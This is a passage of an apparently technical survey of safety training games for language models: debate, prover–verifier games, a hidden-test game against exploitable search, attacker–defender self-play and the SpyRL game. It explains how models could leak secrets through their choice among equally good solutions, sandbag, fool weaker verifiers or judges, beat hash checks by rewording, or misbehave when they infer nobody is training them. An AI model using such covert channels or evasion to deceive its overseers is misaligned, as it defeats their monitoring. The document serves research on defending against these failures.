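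The published protocol's error tolerance depends on a number *d*, which is 150 when *K* is 1. As long as the nudge Δ is less than 1/(16*d*), Alice's chance of winning against an honest Bob stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what the computation would give. The information in the transcript grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, where *T* is the number of rounds, until little about the fact remains hidden. Doubling the nudge or making the debate four times as long reveals four times as much.

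With *d* at 150, the safe nudge is at most 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. Δ²*T* then reaches 1 after almost six million rounds, so this channel is very slow. A player in an ordinary debate has far more freedom because it can choose which true things to mention, so the leak would probably be much faster. Holland and colleagues prove their result only for the formal game and don't test it with language models.

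They also propose a partial fix, which lets Bob object if Alice's recent probabilities have been too high or too low on average. Random errors mostly cancel out over many rounds, but a steady nudge doesn't. If the judge looks back over *W* rounds, Bob can catch a nudge of 1/(*d*√*W*) or more, which is 1/(16*d*) when *W* = 256. A player who nudges by that much then wins at most 1 time in 150, and an honest player with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time.

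The judge has to do more work to check all those rounds, and the fix stops only nudges that always go in the same direction. Alice could alternate between adding and subtracting Δ, adding first if the fact is true and subtracting first if it's false. Her average error would be close to zero, but a reader who knew the pattern could still recover the message.

### Training provers and verifiers

These theorems don't establish whether a neural network can learn to ask good questions. Anil and colleagues addressed this in 2021 with prover–verifier games, in which a prover sends one message about a problem and a weaker verifier, trained alongside it, decides whether to accept.

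In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues trained language models on a game of this type using school mathematics problems. A "helpful" prover earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong ones that it accepted. The provers wrote separately, and the verifier scored one solution at a time, so neither prover could point out mistakes in the other's work. During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but they got worse at judging the sneaky prover's. A sneaky prover that has learned to fool an improving verifier may be very good at fooling people.

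*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) puts games like these into one framework. It describes each game by its channels, and only members of a channel can read the messages it carries. The paper also introduces two of the games below, nip and mnip.

| Game | Who can read what | Problems it can settle in theory |
|---|---|---|
| Single message | The verifier reads one message and can't ask anything | NP |
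| Merlin–Arthur classifier | The verifier reads one message without knowing whether a helpful or an unhelpful prover sent it | MA |
| Debate | Two opposed provers and the verifier all share a channel | PSPACE |
| nip | One prover answers the verifier's questions | PSPACE |
| mnip | Two provers on the same side answer in separate channels | NEXP |

In nip, the verifier tries to be right and the prover tries to get it to accept every time. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that the valid proof systems are exactly the approximate Stackelberg equilibria in which the verifier commits to a questioning strategy and the prover then responds. This fits the requirement that a good verifier hold up against every prover, including one that knows its strategy. The corresponding result for mnip lets the provers agree on a joint plan and shared random numbers beforehand. Both results concern the verifier's worst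 error on any problem, whereas ordinary training reduces its average error.

Hammond and Adam-Day's first experiment had small networks decide whether two drawings of about ten points each had the same structure. A simple method is for the verifier to pick a point in one drawing and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. In nip, verifiers learned to recognise matching pairs almost perfectly. None of the other games they compared improved on the baseline, including mnip, which is more powerful in theory. They think the method is harder to learn with two provers, and it's impossible in the single-message game because the verifier can't ask anything.

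They also used this task to test a version of nip that discourages the kind of leak Holland and colleagues describe. It adds one network trained to draw extra information out of the prover and another trained to imitate the resulting conversations without access to the prover. The prover loses reward when the imitation is poor, because if the imitation is good, the conversations can't have contained much beyond the answer. Giving this penalty more weight generally reduced the leakage, though the relationship was rough.

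The second experiment was closer to real use. GPT-4o acted as the prover and the weaker GPT-4o mini as the verifier, which had to decide whether a Python program solved a given problem. The data contained 4,877 problems, each with one correct program and one with a subtle bug. Half of the bugs changed no more than seven characters. After eight rounds of training, the verifier in every game did better than one trained alone. The gain was largest in nip and mnip, at around 11%.

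Hammond and Adam-Day estimated worst-case performance by running each test problem ten times and counting the problems on which the verifier was wrong every time. By this measure, mnip did best. This is some evidence for keeping the provers apart, because random mistakes aren't enough to make a verifier fail ten times in a row.

Debate did less well here, partly because of the training method. A prover that argues a program is wrong has to find only one bug, while its opponent has to defend every line. This made the verifier reluctant to accept anything. Each round of training then used only the cases the verifier had judged correctly, which were mostly rejections, so it became even more reluctant. When the researchers replaced some of the verifier's decisions with the true answers during training, worst-case performance improved in every game, and debate did particularly well. The verifier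 that trained alone also became much more accurate on average. So which game works best seems to depend a lot on how the verifier is trained.

The comparison between nip and mnip also doesn't isolate the effect of separating the provers, because mnip adds both a second prover and a second channel. Measuring that effect would require training the same two provers twice, once in separate channels and once in a shared one.

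## A hidden test that forces a model to vary its solutions

In the bridge debate from the last section, a player could argue honestly and still choose its evidence to send a message about something else. Any task with many good solutions leaves a model similar freedom. *Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a model that advises researchers on which experiments to run first. Its advice might be sound but never mention the problems the researchers have overlooked. A model that writes code might choose, from many programs that work equally well, the one that is easiest to attack later. If all these solutions earn the same reward, training does not steer the model away from these choices.

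Pfau and Irving call this the exploitable search problem. It concerns low-stakes tasks, where no single output can cause a catastrophe and harm builds up over many outputs. They propose addressing it with a game in which the model writes its solution without seeing a test that its opponent has already chosen. To do well, the model has to vary its solutions enough that it can't keep favouring the ones that serve a hidden aim.

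### Two versions of the problem

Let *x* be a task, *y* a solution and *R*(*x*, *y*) a reward between 0 and 1 that the developer can measure. Nobody can efficiently find the best solution to most tasks, so Pfau and Irving compare the model with an agent whose average reward is nearly optimal. The model's average reward must be within a small amount ε of that agent's. This requirement still allows two kinds of misuse.

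The model might have a secret second reward, *S*(*x*, *y*), and pick whichever high-scoring solution does best on *S*. Or it might know some extra bits, *z*, unrelated to the task, and encode them in its choice of solution. The most it can send this way is the capacity of the channel from *z* to *y*. With four equally good solutions, a model can send two bits per task, so it could leak a 128-bit encryption key in 64 tasks.

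Developers mostly care about the version with a secret reward, but it is awkward to work with because they don't know what *S* is. The version with a covert channel doesn't involve *S*, and solving it would roughly solve the secret-reward version too, because a model whose choices carry little information can't easily steer them toward any aim.

### How much a good score can hide

*Diffuse AI Control on Fuzzy Tasks* (Terekhov, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2026) measured how bad a model's work can be while still getting a good score. Claude Opus 4.6 received sets of research questions taken from recent machine learning papers and proposed ten experiments or theoretical results for each set. Two models scored the proposals: Claude Haiku 4.5, which is weaker than Opus, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could read the original paper and whose scores stood in for the proposals' true quality. An automated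 search then looked for instructions that would make Opus write proposals that Haiku scored high but Sonnet scored low.

It found instructions that led to proposals with nearly the best possible scores from Haiku, but Sonnet rated those proposals below those of GPT-OSS-20B, a much weaker model. The proposals treated every research question as an example of universal laws of learning and hardly engaged with the question. Terekhov and colleagues elicited this behaviour through prompting and did not train on Haiku's scores. Such training might never remove the behaviour, because it already scores so well.

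The attack worked only if the search could adapt to Haiku's scoring rules. A second search found better rules, which withstood further attacks. But that search needed Sonnet's verdicts, and a developer may not have anything comparable.

Auditors may not catch bad choices afterwards either. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, describes tests in which auditors usually found sabotage in the form of wrong code or mathematics. They rarely found harmful design choices, and omissions were the hardest to detect.

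### The game

Pfau and Irving's game is zero-sum and has four steps:

1. Bob reads the task and picks a classifier, which is a test that marks some possible solutions as "evil". He doesn't show it to Alice.
2. Alice writes a solution.
3. If the test doesn't mark her solution, she wins.
4. If the test does mark it, Bob has to produce an unmarked solution that scores about as well. He wins if he can, and Alice wins if he can't.

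Despite the label, Bob may mark anything he likes, harmful or not. Step 4 stops him from simply marking everything.

Suppose a task has four equally good solutions and all other solutions score worse. Bob should accept exactly one of the four. If he accepted two, Alice would have two ways to win, and if he accepted none, he would have nothing to produce in step 4.

If Alice always writes the first solution, Bob can accept only the second and win every time. If she writes the first 70% of the time and the others 10% each, he can accept one of the others and win 90% of the time. She does best by writing each solution a quarter of the time, which wins her a quarter of the games whichever one Bob accepts. Bob also has to choose at random with equal odds, because if he accepted one solution more often than the rest, Alice could learn to write that one. This is the only Nash equilibrium, and with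 *n* equally good solutions Alice wins one game in *n*.

Alice has to randomise here even though the reward treats all four solutions alike, whereas in the blind preference game a model needed to randomise only when preferences formed a cycle.

Pfau and Irving analyse only the hidden test in their post. The last two rows of the next table come from a separate calculation that keeps the same payoffs but changes what the players can see.

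| What the players see | Alice wins | What Alice's reward encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sees the other's choice | 25% | Writing all four solutions equally often |
| Alice sees the test before writing | 100% | Writing any solution the test accepts |
| Bob sees the solution before choosing the test | 0% | Nothing in particular |

If Alice can see the test, she writes a solution it accepts. If the test accepts no solution, Bob has no alternative to offer and she still wins. Bob loses either way, so he has no reason to vary his tests or to exclude the solution Alice secretly prefers.

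If Bob chooses the test after reading Alice's solution, he picks one that rejects it and accepts a different solution. Alice then loses whatever she writes, so her reward gives her no reason to vary her solutions.

Bob can know how often Alice writes each solution without spoiling the game, as long as he can't see which solution she has written. The same is true of publishing the odds in rock-paper-scissors.

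### What variety rules out

If many of the high-scoring solutions are harmful, Alice could write them all equally often and still do a lot of harm. Pfau and Irving therefore add a symmetric-solutions assumption, which is that every bad output has a good one near it with a similar visible reward. This would be true if every bad program were a good program with a subtle flaw that somebody could remove without lowering its score much. At least half of the high-scoring solutions would then be good, and so would at least half of what Alice writes at equilibrium. Pfau and Irving call this a weak goal and treat it as a starting point.

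Strictly, the bound requires each bad solution to have its own good partner. Suppose one of the four solutions is a clean program and the other three are the same program with different flaws. Every bad solution has a good one nearby, but Alice writes a flawed program 75% of the time. Real code may well be like this, since there are usually many ways to spoil a working program.

A bound of one half is no use against a single disastrous flaw, but it could help against an aim that needs many outputs to fit together. Suppose a backdoor works only if ten separate programs each contain one piece of it, and a quarter of the good solutions for each program contain the right piece. A model that chooses freely can plant all ten pieces, while one that chooses uniformly and independently among the good solutions would do so only about once in a million attempts, although it would still have a 94% chance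 of planting at least one.

The game doesn't necessarily close the covert channel, a problem Pfau and Irving set aside when they designed it. Suppose Alice has seen a random two-bit password and assigns one of the four solutions to each possible password. If Bob doesn't know the password, all four solutions are equally likely from his point of view, so he wins no more often than before. But anyone who knows Alice's code can read the password from her solution. If Bob knows both the password and the code, he can predict her solution, accept a different one and win every time. The game would therefore stop leaks only if Bob could see any secret that Alice might pass on.

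### Simpler ways to make a model vary its output

A developer could reward variety directly by adding a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the model's choices are. GFlowNets, a related family of methods, train a model to produce each solution with a probability proportional to its reward. If training reached the optimum, equally good solutions would be equally likely. The hidden-test game leads to the same result when computing power is unlimited.

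Pfau and Irving expect this optimum to be unreachable for most tasks. A model that falls short of it can raise its entropy without becoming safer, for example by keeping a security flaw and choosing its variable names at random.

Something similar happened in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which trained models to get around another model's safety training. It compared three models trained for 200 steps that differed only in how the training handled entropy. A standard entropy bonus raised the final entropy per token from 1.02 to 1.60 and lowered the attacks' success rate by about 10 percentage points. The wording became more varied, but the sampled attacks all used the same approach.

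Theorists often enforce randomness with a hash function, which turns any text into a string of bits that looks random. A developer could pick a hash function with *k* bits of output and accept only solutions whose hash is all zeros, which is about one solution in 2^*k*. By raising *k* until the reward starts to fall, the developer could estimate roughly how many equally good solutions there are and leave the model few to choose from.

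With *k* = 10, a model would need about 1,000 tries to find a solution that passes. But a long program contains so many free choices of spacing, comments and names that *k* might have to be in the thousands, and then no efficient algorithm could find a passing solution.

A model could also cheat. UK AISI points out that if the hash depends on the exact text, a model can keep the solution it wants and reword it until the hash meets the requirement. The model might also do badly on purpose as *k* rises, so that the developer stops raising *k* too early and leaves it with more choice.

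### Short prompts as tests

Pfau and Irving think the game could work better than an entropy bonus if Bob can choose only from a small set of tests. In one version, Bob writes a short prompt, *b*, such as "your solution must draw on paper X". A base model, trained only to predict text, then calculates how likely Alice's solution is with and without this prompt. The test marks her solution *y* if

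P(*y* | *x*, *b*) < P(*y* | *x*),

which means that the prompt makes it less likely. Bob can use the same prompt to write his own solution. The players don't exchange any messages, so training is simpler than it would be for a conversation between them.

A short prompt can describe a design choice or a type of security flaw but not an arbitrary renaming of fifty variables, so Alice has little to gain by varying details like that. If the prompts need to grow only with the logarithm of the solution's length to describe everything relevant to safety, Pfau and Irving expect training to converge exponentially faster than with an entropy bonus on individual tokens.

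The guarantee now depends on whether short prompts can separate every kind of harmful output from other outputs. A flaw that takes pages to describe might go undetected. Bob also has to look for useful prompts, which he might not do if he shared Alice's hidden aim.

### When a critic would be enough

In the discussion under *Unexploitable search*, one commenter doubted that the research-advice example involves equally good solutions. If people can recognise an overlooked problem when somebody points it out, advice that mentions it should beat advice that doesn't. A model that leaves it out is then sandbagging (doing worse on purpose). A debate opponent could expose the omission if training had taught that opponent its best arguments.

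The reply gave two cases in which a critic might not be enough. A harmful solution might be easy for the model to find but very hard to explain to a person. Or the harm might build up over many steps, none of which looks wrong by itself, while each reviewer sees only part of the work. In either case, Bob's tests don't have to explain the harm, because they can work indirectly by forcing Alice to vary her solutions.

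### Could the game make a harmless model worse?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a more serious objection. If Bob's tests are about harm, he can also use them to accept only harmful solutions.

Suppose Bob has just two tests, one that accepts only secure code and one that accepts only insecure code, and both kinds of code can score equally well. If Alice always writes secure code, Bob picks the second test and wins every time. At equilibrium she writes insecure code half the time, even if she would never have written any without the game. Greenblatt couldn't see how to change the incentive from doing harm about half the time to doing almost none.

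One of the post's two authors replied that most high-scoring solutions are probably harmless. If one in a hundred is insecure, a model that is equally likely to choose each one writes insecure code 1% of the time. Greenblatt answered that this assumes variety across all solutions, an ideal that the smaller set of tests was supposed to make unnecessary.

According to the reply, only a small share of short prompts concern safety. If Alice is already harmless, Bob will mostly pick tests of harmless features that she rarely varies. If she has a hidden aim, he'll pick tests that outputs serving that aim tend to fail. He also does better with narrow tests than with broad ones. Reversing a test for a particular flaw therefore helps him little, since the reversed test accepts nearly everything.

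This weakens the pressure toward harm but doesn't remove it, since a narrow test can also accept only solutions with a certain flaw. If Bob has a hundred tests that don't overlap, and one of them accepts only insecure code, Alice should write insecure code 1% of the time instead of half the time.

How much this matters depends on what the developer needs. The reply distinguished three levels of safety, each with a stronger assumption about Bob's tests:

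| What the developer wants | What has to be true of the tests |
|---|---|
| Alice covers almost all reasonable options, such as the experiments a researcher might sensibly run | It is enough for Alice to pass almost every test some of the time |
| Alice may do some harm, but can't keep serving the same hidden aim | It is enough for her to spread her choices over all the tests relevant to safety |
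| Alice rarely does harm of any kind | Far more tests rule out every kind of harm than allow any |

The reply largely accepted Greenblatt's objection to the last of these and expressed doubt that the assumption would hold for backdoors in code. The other two looked more achievable, because a solution that satisfies many of Bob's tests at once should be hard to find. A solution that served many harmful aims would probably look bad enough for the ordinary reward or an audit to catch it. If this is right, the game might stop a model from assembling the ten-part backdoor but would not stop it from writing insecure code.

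### Staying close to what a person would write

Greenblatt preferred to penalise the model for writing things a person would be unlikely to write. A person takes over partway through one of the model's answers and continues it as well and as safely as they can. A second model learns to imitate these continuations. Training then applies a KL penalty to the first model, like the one in preference training, for departing from the second.

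Suppose people would write each of three harmless solutions 33% of the time and a harmful one 1% of the time. If all four earn the same reward, the policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty uses these same probabilities, so it writes the harmful one 1% of the time, compared with 25% at the equilibrium of the hidden-test game. A policy that always wrote the harmful solution would have a KL of 4.6, so its penalty would also be large.

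But the penalty is less useful when people often make the same bad choice as the model. If half of all researchers would overlook some problem, a model that always leaves it out has a KL of only 0.7.

The imitator might have hidden aims. *An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning*, a write-up of Greenblatt's ideas, explains how it could act on them even after learning to imitate people as well as it can. Halfway through an answer, it might notice a mistake that a person would not have made. It could then conclude that a machine wrote the text so far, that nobody is training it on this answer, and that it can safely misbehave.

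People continue answers that the model has started, which is meant to prevent this by including machine-written text in training. They write a short piece at a time so that the model can't confidently infer who wrote the preceding text. The write-up suggests pieces of around 200 words for systems like current language models. The pieces may have to be much shorter, and so more expensive to collect, when the imitator is used to penalise a model trained by reinforcement learning, because that model's text is more obviously not human.

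In reply, the post's author agreed that such a penalty would also be worth using, and might be the better method if capable people were cheaply available. But the post is partly about AI systems doing AI research at or above human level. Human continuations may not be good enough for that work, and the method needs a steady supply of new ones.

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) raise another problem in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. In an unfamiliar situation, an imitator that isn't sure what a person would do gives some probability to actions the person would never take. A model trained by reinforcement learning can exploit this by taking those actions while staying close to the imitator. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain.

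### What an experiment would have to show

No published experiment appears to have tested the hidden-test game, and there seems to be no new theory of how it behaves when players have limited computing power. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* lists GFlowNets, entropy bonuses, KL penalties and games that encourage diversity as possible solutions to test, and says AISI knows of no earlier work on the question. It also asks for a simple benchmark that would show when a model is exploiting its free choices. On the theory, AISI asks whether anyone can prove that a system is choosing arbitrarily among equally good options.

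The discussion under *Unexploitable search* includes a proposal to train a model on examples of insecure code until it writes insecure code itself, and then train it on the game. The game would look useful if the rate of insecure code fell back to its original level, and if the number of training steps needed grew only in proportion to the number of insecure examples. Training a model that had never learned to write insecure code on the same game would test Greenblatt's worry that the game makes harmless models worse.

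## Players who see each other's messages but not each other's reasoning or instructions

In the hidden-test game, Bob conceals his move until Alice has finished hers. In other games, players see every message but not each other's private information, such as their reasoning or the documents they have read. For example, the startup facing a possible bluff saw the large company's announcement but not whether a product existed. This is easy to arrange with language models, because a model writes out its reasoning before its answer and the training program passes on only the answer.

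### An attacker and a defender in one model

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained a model to attack itself. In their method, Self-RedTeam, one model plays two roles:

1. The attacker receives a seed, which is a plainly worded request. Half the seeds are harmful and half are harmless.
2. It reasons in private and rewrites the seed, so that a harmful request looks innocent or a harmless one looks suspicious.
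3. The defender reads the rewritten prompt but not the attacker's reasoning. It also reasons in private, then replies.
4. A judge model, WildGuard, decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal.

The defender wins or loses one amount for the harmfulness of its reply and another for refusing or answering correctly. If each is worth 1 point, it scores:

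| Reply | To a harmful prompt | To a harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 2 | 0 |
| Harmless answer | 0 | 2 |
| Harmful answer | −2 | 0 |

The attacker gets the opposite of the defender's score. It also earns a bonus if the judge gives the rewritten prompt the same label as the seed, which keeps harmless prompts in the game. Without them, the defender could score well by refusing everything. Both players get a small reward for using the right format. Neither reward is subtracted from the other player's score, so the full game isn't quite zero-sum.

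In each training step, the current model plays a batch of rounds, and its weights change to favour what worked in either role. Liu and colleagues found it critical to scale the rewards separately for each role. The defender also sees some seeds in their original form. In the main version, the model trains at the same time on examples of ordinary helpful answers, because training on the game alone made it worse at conversation.

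### What the guarantee covers

Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender replies safely to every possible prompt. The proof uses a simpler payoff, in which a harmful reply scores −1, a refusal 0 and a helpful, safe reply up to 1. Suppose the defender gives a harmful reply to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so at equilibrium the defender's payoff must be −1. But the defender could get 0 by refusing everything, so its strategy is not the best response that an equilibrium requires.

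This works if the defender always gives the same reply to the same prompt. If it samples its replies, as language models usually do, the proof shows only that their average score is safe. Suppose the attacker always sends a request for which refusing is the best reply, and the defender would answer some other prompt helpfully half the time and harmfully half the time. The scores for those answers average 0, so the attacker has no reason to switch to that prompt, and the defender loses nothing because the prompt never comes up. This is a Nash equilibrium, but a user who sent that prompt would get a harmful answer half the time.

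*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026), a similar system with separate models for the two roles, closes this gap by requiring a subgame perfect equilibrium, which also covers the prompts the attacker never sends. In this equilibrium, the defender never gives a reply that scores below 0, because it can always refuse and score at least 0.

A safe defender may still be useless. In the simpler game, refusing everything is also part of a Nash equilibrium if the attacker sends only requests that deserve a refusal. Researchers at King's College London make a similar criticism of self-play with shared weights, according to NeuronFeed's *researchers expose critical flaws in ai safety self play training methods*. The harmless seeds are meant to keep the defender from refusing everything.

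The guarantee also depends on the judge, WildGuard. If it misses a kind of harm, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting that harm, so nothing in training rewards finding or removing it. A debater could tell the judge what was wrong with the reply, but this attacker moves first and never comments on the reply.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) shows how self-play can fail when the judge has no correct answers to compare with. On school mathematics problems, training raised the share of solutions the judge accepted from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Checking with other judges may not catch the problem. After training, judges from three model families all accepted 255 answers that they had not all accepted before, including 117 that had previously fooled none of them.

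Stopping slightly short of equilibrium would be less serious if neither player could gain much by changing its strategy. Suppose neither could gain more than 0.01. The defender's average score must then be at least −0.01, because otherwise it could gain more than 0.01 by refusing everything. No single prompt can lower that score by more than another 0.01, so if every safe reply scores 0, the defender gives a harmful reply to the worst possible prompt at most 2% of the time. This bound requires that no possible prompt would gain the attacker more than 0.01, whereas training shows only that the current attacker hasn't found one.

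### What hiding the reasoning adds

In theory, hiding the attacker's reasoning does not strengthen Self-RedTeam's guarantee. The defender's score depends only on the prompt and the reply, and the defender sees the whole prompt, so its best reply is the same whatever the attacker was thinking.

A defender may not recognize a disguised request from the message alone, but the attacker's reasoning would reveal the disguise. Showing the defender this reasoning would make the game easier for it but prepare it poorly for deployment, where it won't see the plans of people who try to misuse it.

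Secrecy matters more in MAGIC, because its refusal reward depends on the original seed, which the defender never sees. Even if an answer looks harmless to the judge, the defender should refuse when the prompt is more likely to have come from a harmful seed than from a harmless one. If the attacker turns both kinds of seed into the same borderline prompt, the defender can't tell which kind it came from, and the defender's refusal score averages zero. If the defender could read the attacker's reasoning, it would know the seed and could choose correctly every time. Self-RedTeam avoids this problem by labelling the rewritten prompt rather than the seed.

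### Experiments with a moving and a fixed opponent

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B, and those for the trained models are averages over several runs. The first two columns show how often the model gave harmful replies to disguised harmful prompts from two benchmarks. The third shows how often it answered harmless prompts designed to look suspicious. "Chat examples" are the ordinary helpful answers mentioned above.

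| Training | Harmful replies, WildGuardTest | Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts answered | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 9.4% | 51.4% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 5.4% | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Self-play without reasoning | 4.7% | 30.8% | 94.8% | 37.7% |
| Fixed attacks and chat examples | 12.2% | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
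| Self-play and chat examples | 8.0% | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

Self-play made the model safer than training on fixed attacks did, but the model also refused slightly more harmless prompts. The advantage was less consistent with Llama-3.1-8B. In one set of runs with chat examples, 19.2% of replies on WildJailbreak were harmful after self-play, compared with 26.3% after training on fixed attacks, but self-play did slightly worse on two other tests.

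The effect on the attacker was clearer. An attacker that trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, even when the seeds were very different. With self-play, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks, and the attacks were 17.8% more varied by a measure of meaning. Like the follower that trained against a fixed leader, the attacker with a fixed defender could keep exploiting the first weakness it found. *GPT-Red* (2026), which trained an attacker against several defenders at once, also found that defenders became most robust when their attackers kept learning.

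The version without reasoning tests the value of reasoning, not the value of keeping it secret. To test secrecy, Liu and colleagues would have to let the defender read the attacker's reasoning. Reasoning made little difference to Qwen's safety or refusals, but a lot to Llama's. Without it, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to only 0.9% of the WildJailbreak attacks but answered just 45.2% of the harmless prompts. With it, the model gave harmful replies to 14.4% of the attacks and answered 83.2% of the harmless prompts, which rose to 90.8% when chat examples were added. Attacks were also least varied when the players couldn't reason.

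None of these models is close to the theorem's equilibrium, where the harmful-reply rate would be zero. X-Teaming, an automated attacker that plans over several turns, still succeeded against the trained Qwen2.5-14B for 66% of harmful requests, down from 76% before training. The gains don't seem to be just an artifact of WildGuard's scoring. Judges other than WildGuard scored X-Teaming and two other adaptive attacks, and all three became less successful. A model trained with Qwen3Guard as the judge also improved when WildGuard scored it.

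Using one model for both roles may limit the gains. Wen and colleagues argue that the roles pull the same weights in opposite directions. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) measured this conflict and found it small but real, at about two and a half times the size expected by chance. The conflict disappeared when each role had its own set of added weights.

### One player who has read less

Self-RedTeam needs an outside judge. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SpyRL, a method built on a game in which the players judge one another and the program can check their verdicts. The game is modelled on the party game *Who Is the Spy?*, which *Vision-Zero* (2025) had already adapted for models that work with images.

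Five copies of a model get the same task, such as summarising a government report. Four, the civilians, read the whole report. The fifth, the spy, reads a copy with one continuous passage, 20% of the text, blanked out. Each player writes a summary without seeing the others', then reads all five and votes for the one it thinks the spy wrote. A correct vote earns 1 point. Scoring the votes requires no judgment of quality because the program chose the spy.

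Let *m* be the number of votes for the spy, *m*_j the number for civilian *j*, and *c* the average number per civilian. The rewards for writing are

- −β(*m* − *c*) for the spy,
- (β/4)(*m* − *c*) − λ(*m*_j − *c*) for civilian *j*,

where β and λ set the strength of the two effects. These rewards add up to zero. Suppose both weights are 1, the spy gets three votes and one civilian gets two. Then *c* is 0.5, the spy scores −2.5, the suspected civilian scores −0.875 and the other three score 1.125 each. A civilian therefore wants the others to catch the spy and wants to look less suspicious than its fellow civilians.

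Training alternates between voting and writing. The voters train until they find the spy about 90% of the time, and then the writers train until the voters are wrong about 40% of the time. As in Self-RedTeam, the program compares each player's reward with the usual reward for its role. Without this correction, the spy's handicap counts as bad writing, and training left a 4-billion-parameter model worse than when it started.

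### What the votes reward

A voter who wants to be right should pick the text most likely to have come from a spy rather than a civilian. A player can be cleared by a correct detail from the passage blanked out of the spy's copy, which other civilians can check against their own copies. Good prose doesn't clear anyone if the spy can write it too. Civilians don't know which passage is missing, so they have a reason to draw on the whole report, much as Alice has to vary her solutions when she can't see Bob's test.

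This differs slightly from what a good summary needs. An obscure figure from an appendix is better proof that a player has read the report than its main conclusion, which a spy could probably infer from the rest. Using every element of a story prompt would clear the writer of suspicion even if the story were dull.

The reward also becomes less informative as the spy gets better at hiding. If the voters can only guess, every writer expects the same number of votes and the reward doesn't measure quality. The training schedule avoids this by returning to training the voters before they are reduced to guessing, so SpyRL relies on avoiding an equilibrium in which nobody can find the spy.

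To check whether votes reflect quality, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rank the five texts in 100 games for each of two tasks. Texts with more votes ranked lower on average. But the spy, who has less information, should both write worse texts and attract more votes, which could produce this pattern even if votes among civilians were random. Comparing only the civilians' texts with one another would be a better test.

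### Results

Qwen3-4B's outputs improved after training. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's summaries of government reports to the original model's in 74.6% of comparisons, and its stories in 81.3%. Ten PhD students who didn't know which model wrote each story preferred the trained model's 80% to 85% of the time. The model's accuracy on Math500, a set of competition problems, rose from 68.2% to 79.5%.

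SpyRL was about as good as training on GPT-4o's scores against a list of criteria, winning 48.9% of comparisons on one set of story prompts. It did better on novelty and emotion and worse on coherence and consistency. The votes probably reward literary quality partly because the writers' instructions require a turning point and fresh imagery, and the voters also assess the texts against criteria for the task. SpyRL therefore doesn't remove the model's own taste from the reward, although a voter who relies on that taste and picks the wrong player gets no reward.

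Both the spy and the changing voters seem to matter. On Math500, accuracy reached only 71.6% when every player had the full text and 72.3% when the voters stayed fixed. Training a model simply to win social games is less reliable. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) rewarded only the final result and found little consistent improvement. SpyRL has one round, and its vote counts give each writer more information than a win or a loss would.

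The gains also did not extend far beyond the training task. Training on stories slightly improved summaries, and training on summaries slightly improved stories, but the model trained on mathematics won only 40.9% of story comparisons with the original model.

The same model also learns to play the spy, which is rewarded for writing about a document with a missing passage as if nothing were missing. The model could carry this habit into ordinary use. Wang and colleagues say the writing stage aims for outputs that are better and "more deceptive", but their win rates and accuracy scores don't measure whether the habit carries over. A direct test would be to give the trained model a report with a page missing and see whether it mentions the gap or makes up the contents.

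## Rewarding agreement between players who do not confer

SpyRL can check its players' votes because the program has a record of who the spy is. Sometimes nobody knows the correct answer, as when several models rate the strength of the evidence for a new drug. Peer prediction is a family of reward schemes for such cases. Players answer the same question separately, and each player's reward depends on how its answer relates to the others'. Economists designed these schemes for people, such as students who grade each other's essays.

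The players normally cannot observe each other. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) formally assumes this. The game isn't zero-sum, because both players gain when their reports agree.

*A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (Prelec, 2004) asked each player for an answer and a forecast of everyone else's answers, and rewarded answers that were more common than forecast. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) rewarded each report for how well it predicted the report of a randomly chosen peer. According to *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), the 2005 paper's result is that when players start from the same beliefs, each does best by reporting honestly if the others do, even though nobody observes the truth.

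Prelec's guarantee requires an infinite number of players, and Miller and colleagues' scheme requires an operator who knows how the players' evidence is distributed. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) avoids both requirements by comparing the players' reports on several questions.

### What different kinds of agreement earn

Suppose the answer to every question is either yes or no, with equal probability. Two players study each question separately. Each player's evidence points to the right answer 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If both report honestly, both are right 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both are wrong 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so they agree 68% of the time.

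If each agreement earned a point, honesty would be a Nash equilibrium. A player who always said yes while the other answered honestly would match only half the time. But if both players always said yes, they would match every time and earn 1 point per question, instead of the 0.68 they would average by being honest. Equilibria like this, in which players score higher than they would by being honest but reveal nothing, were for many years the main weakness of peer prediction, according to *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016).

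The operator subtracts the agreement that would occur anyway. To estimate it, the operator compares one player's report on one question with the other player's report on an unrelated question. The score is the rate of agreement on the same question minus the rate of agreement on unrelated questions.

| What the players do | Agreement on the same question | Agreement across questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
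| Both report honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Both always say yes | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| One is honest and the other copies its report | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
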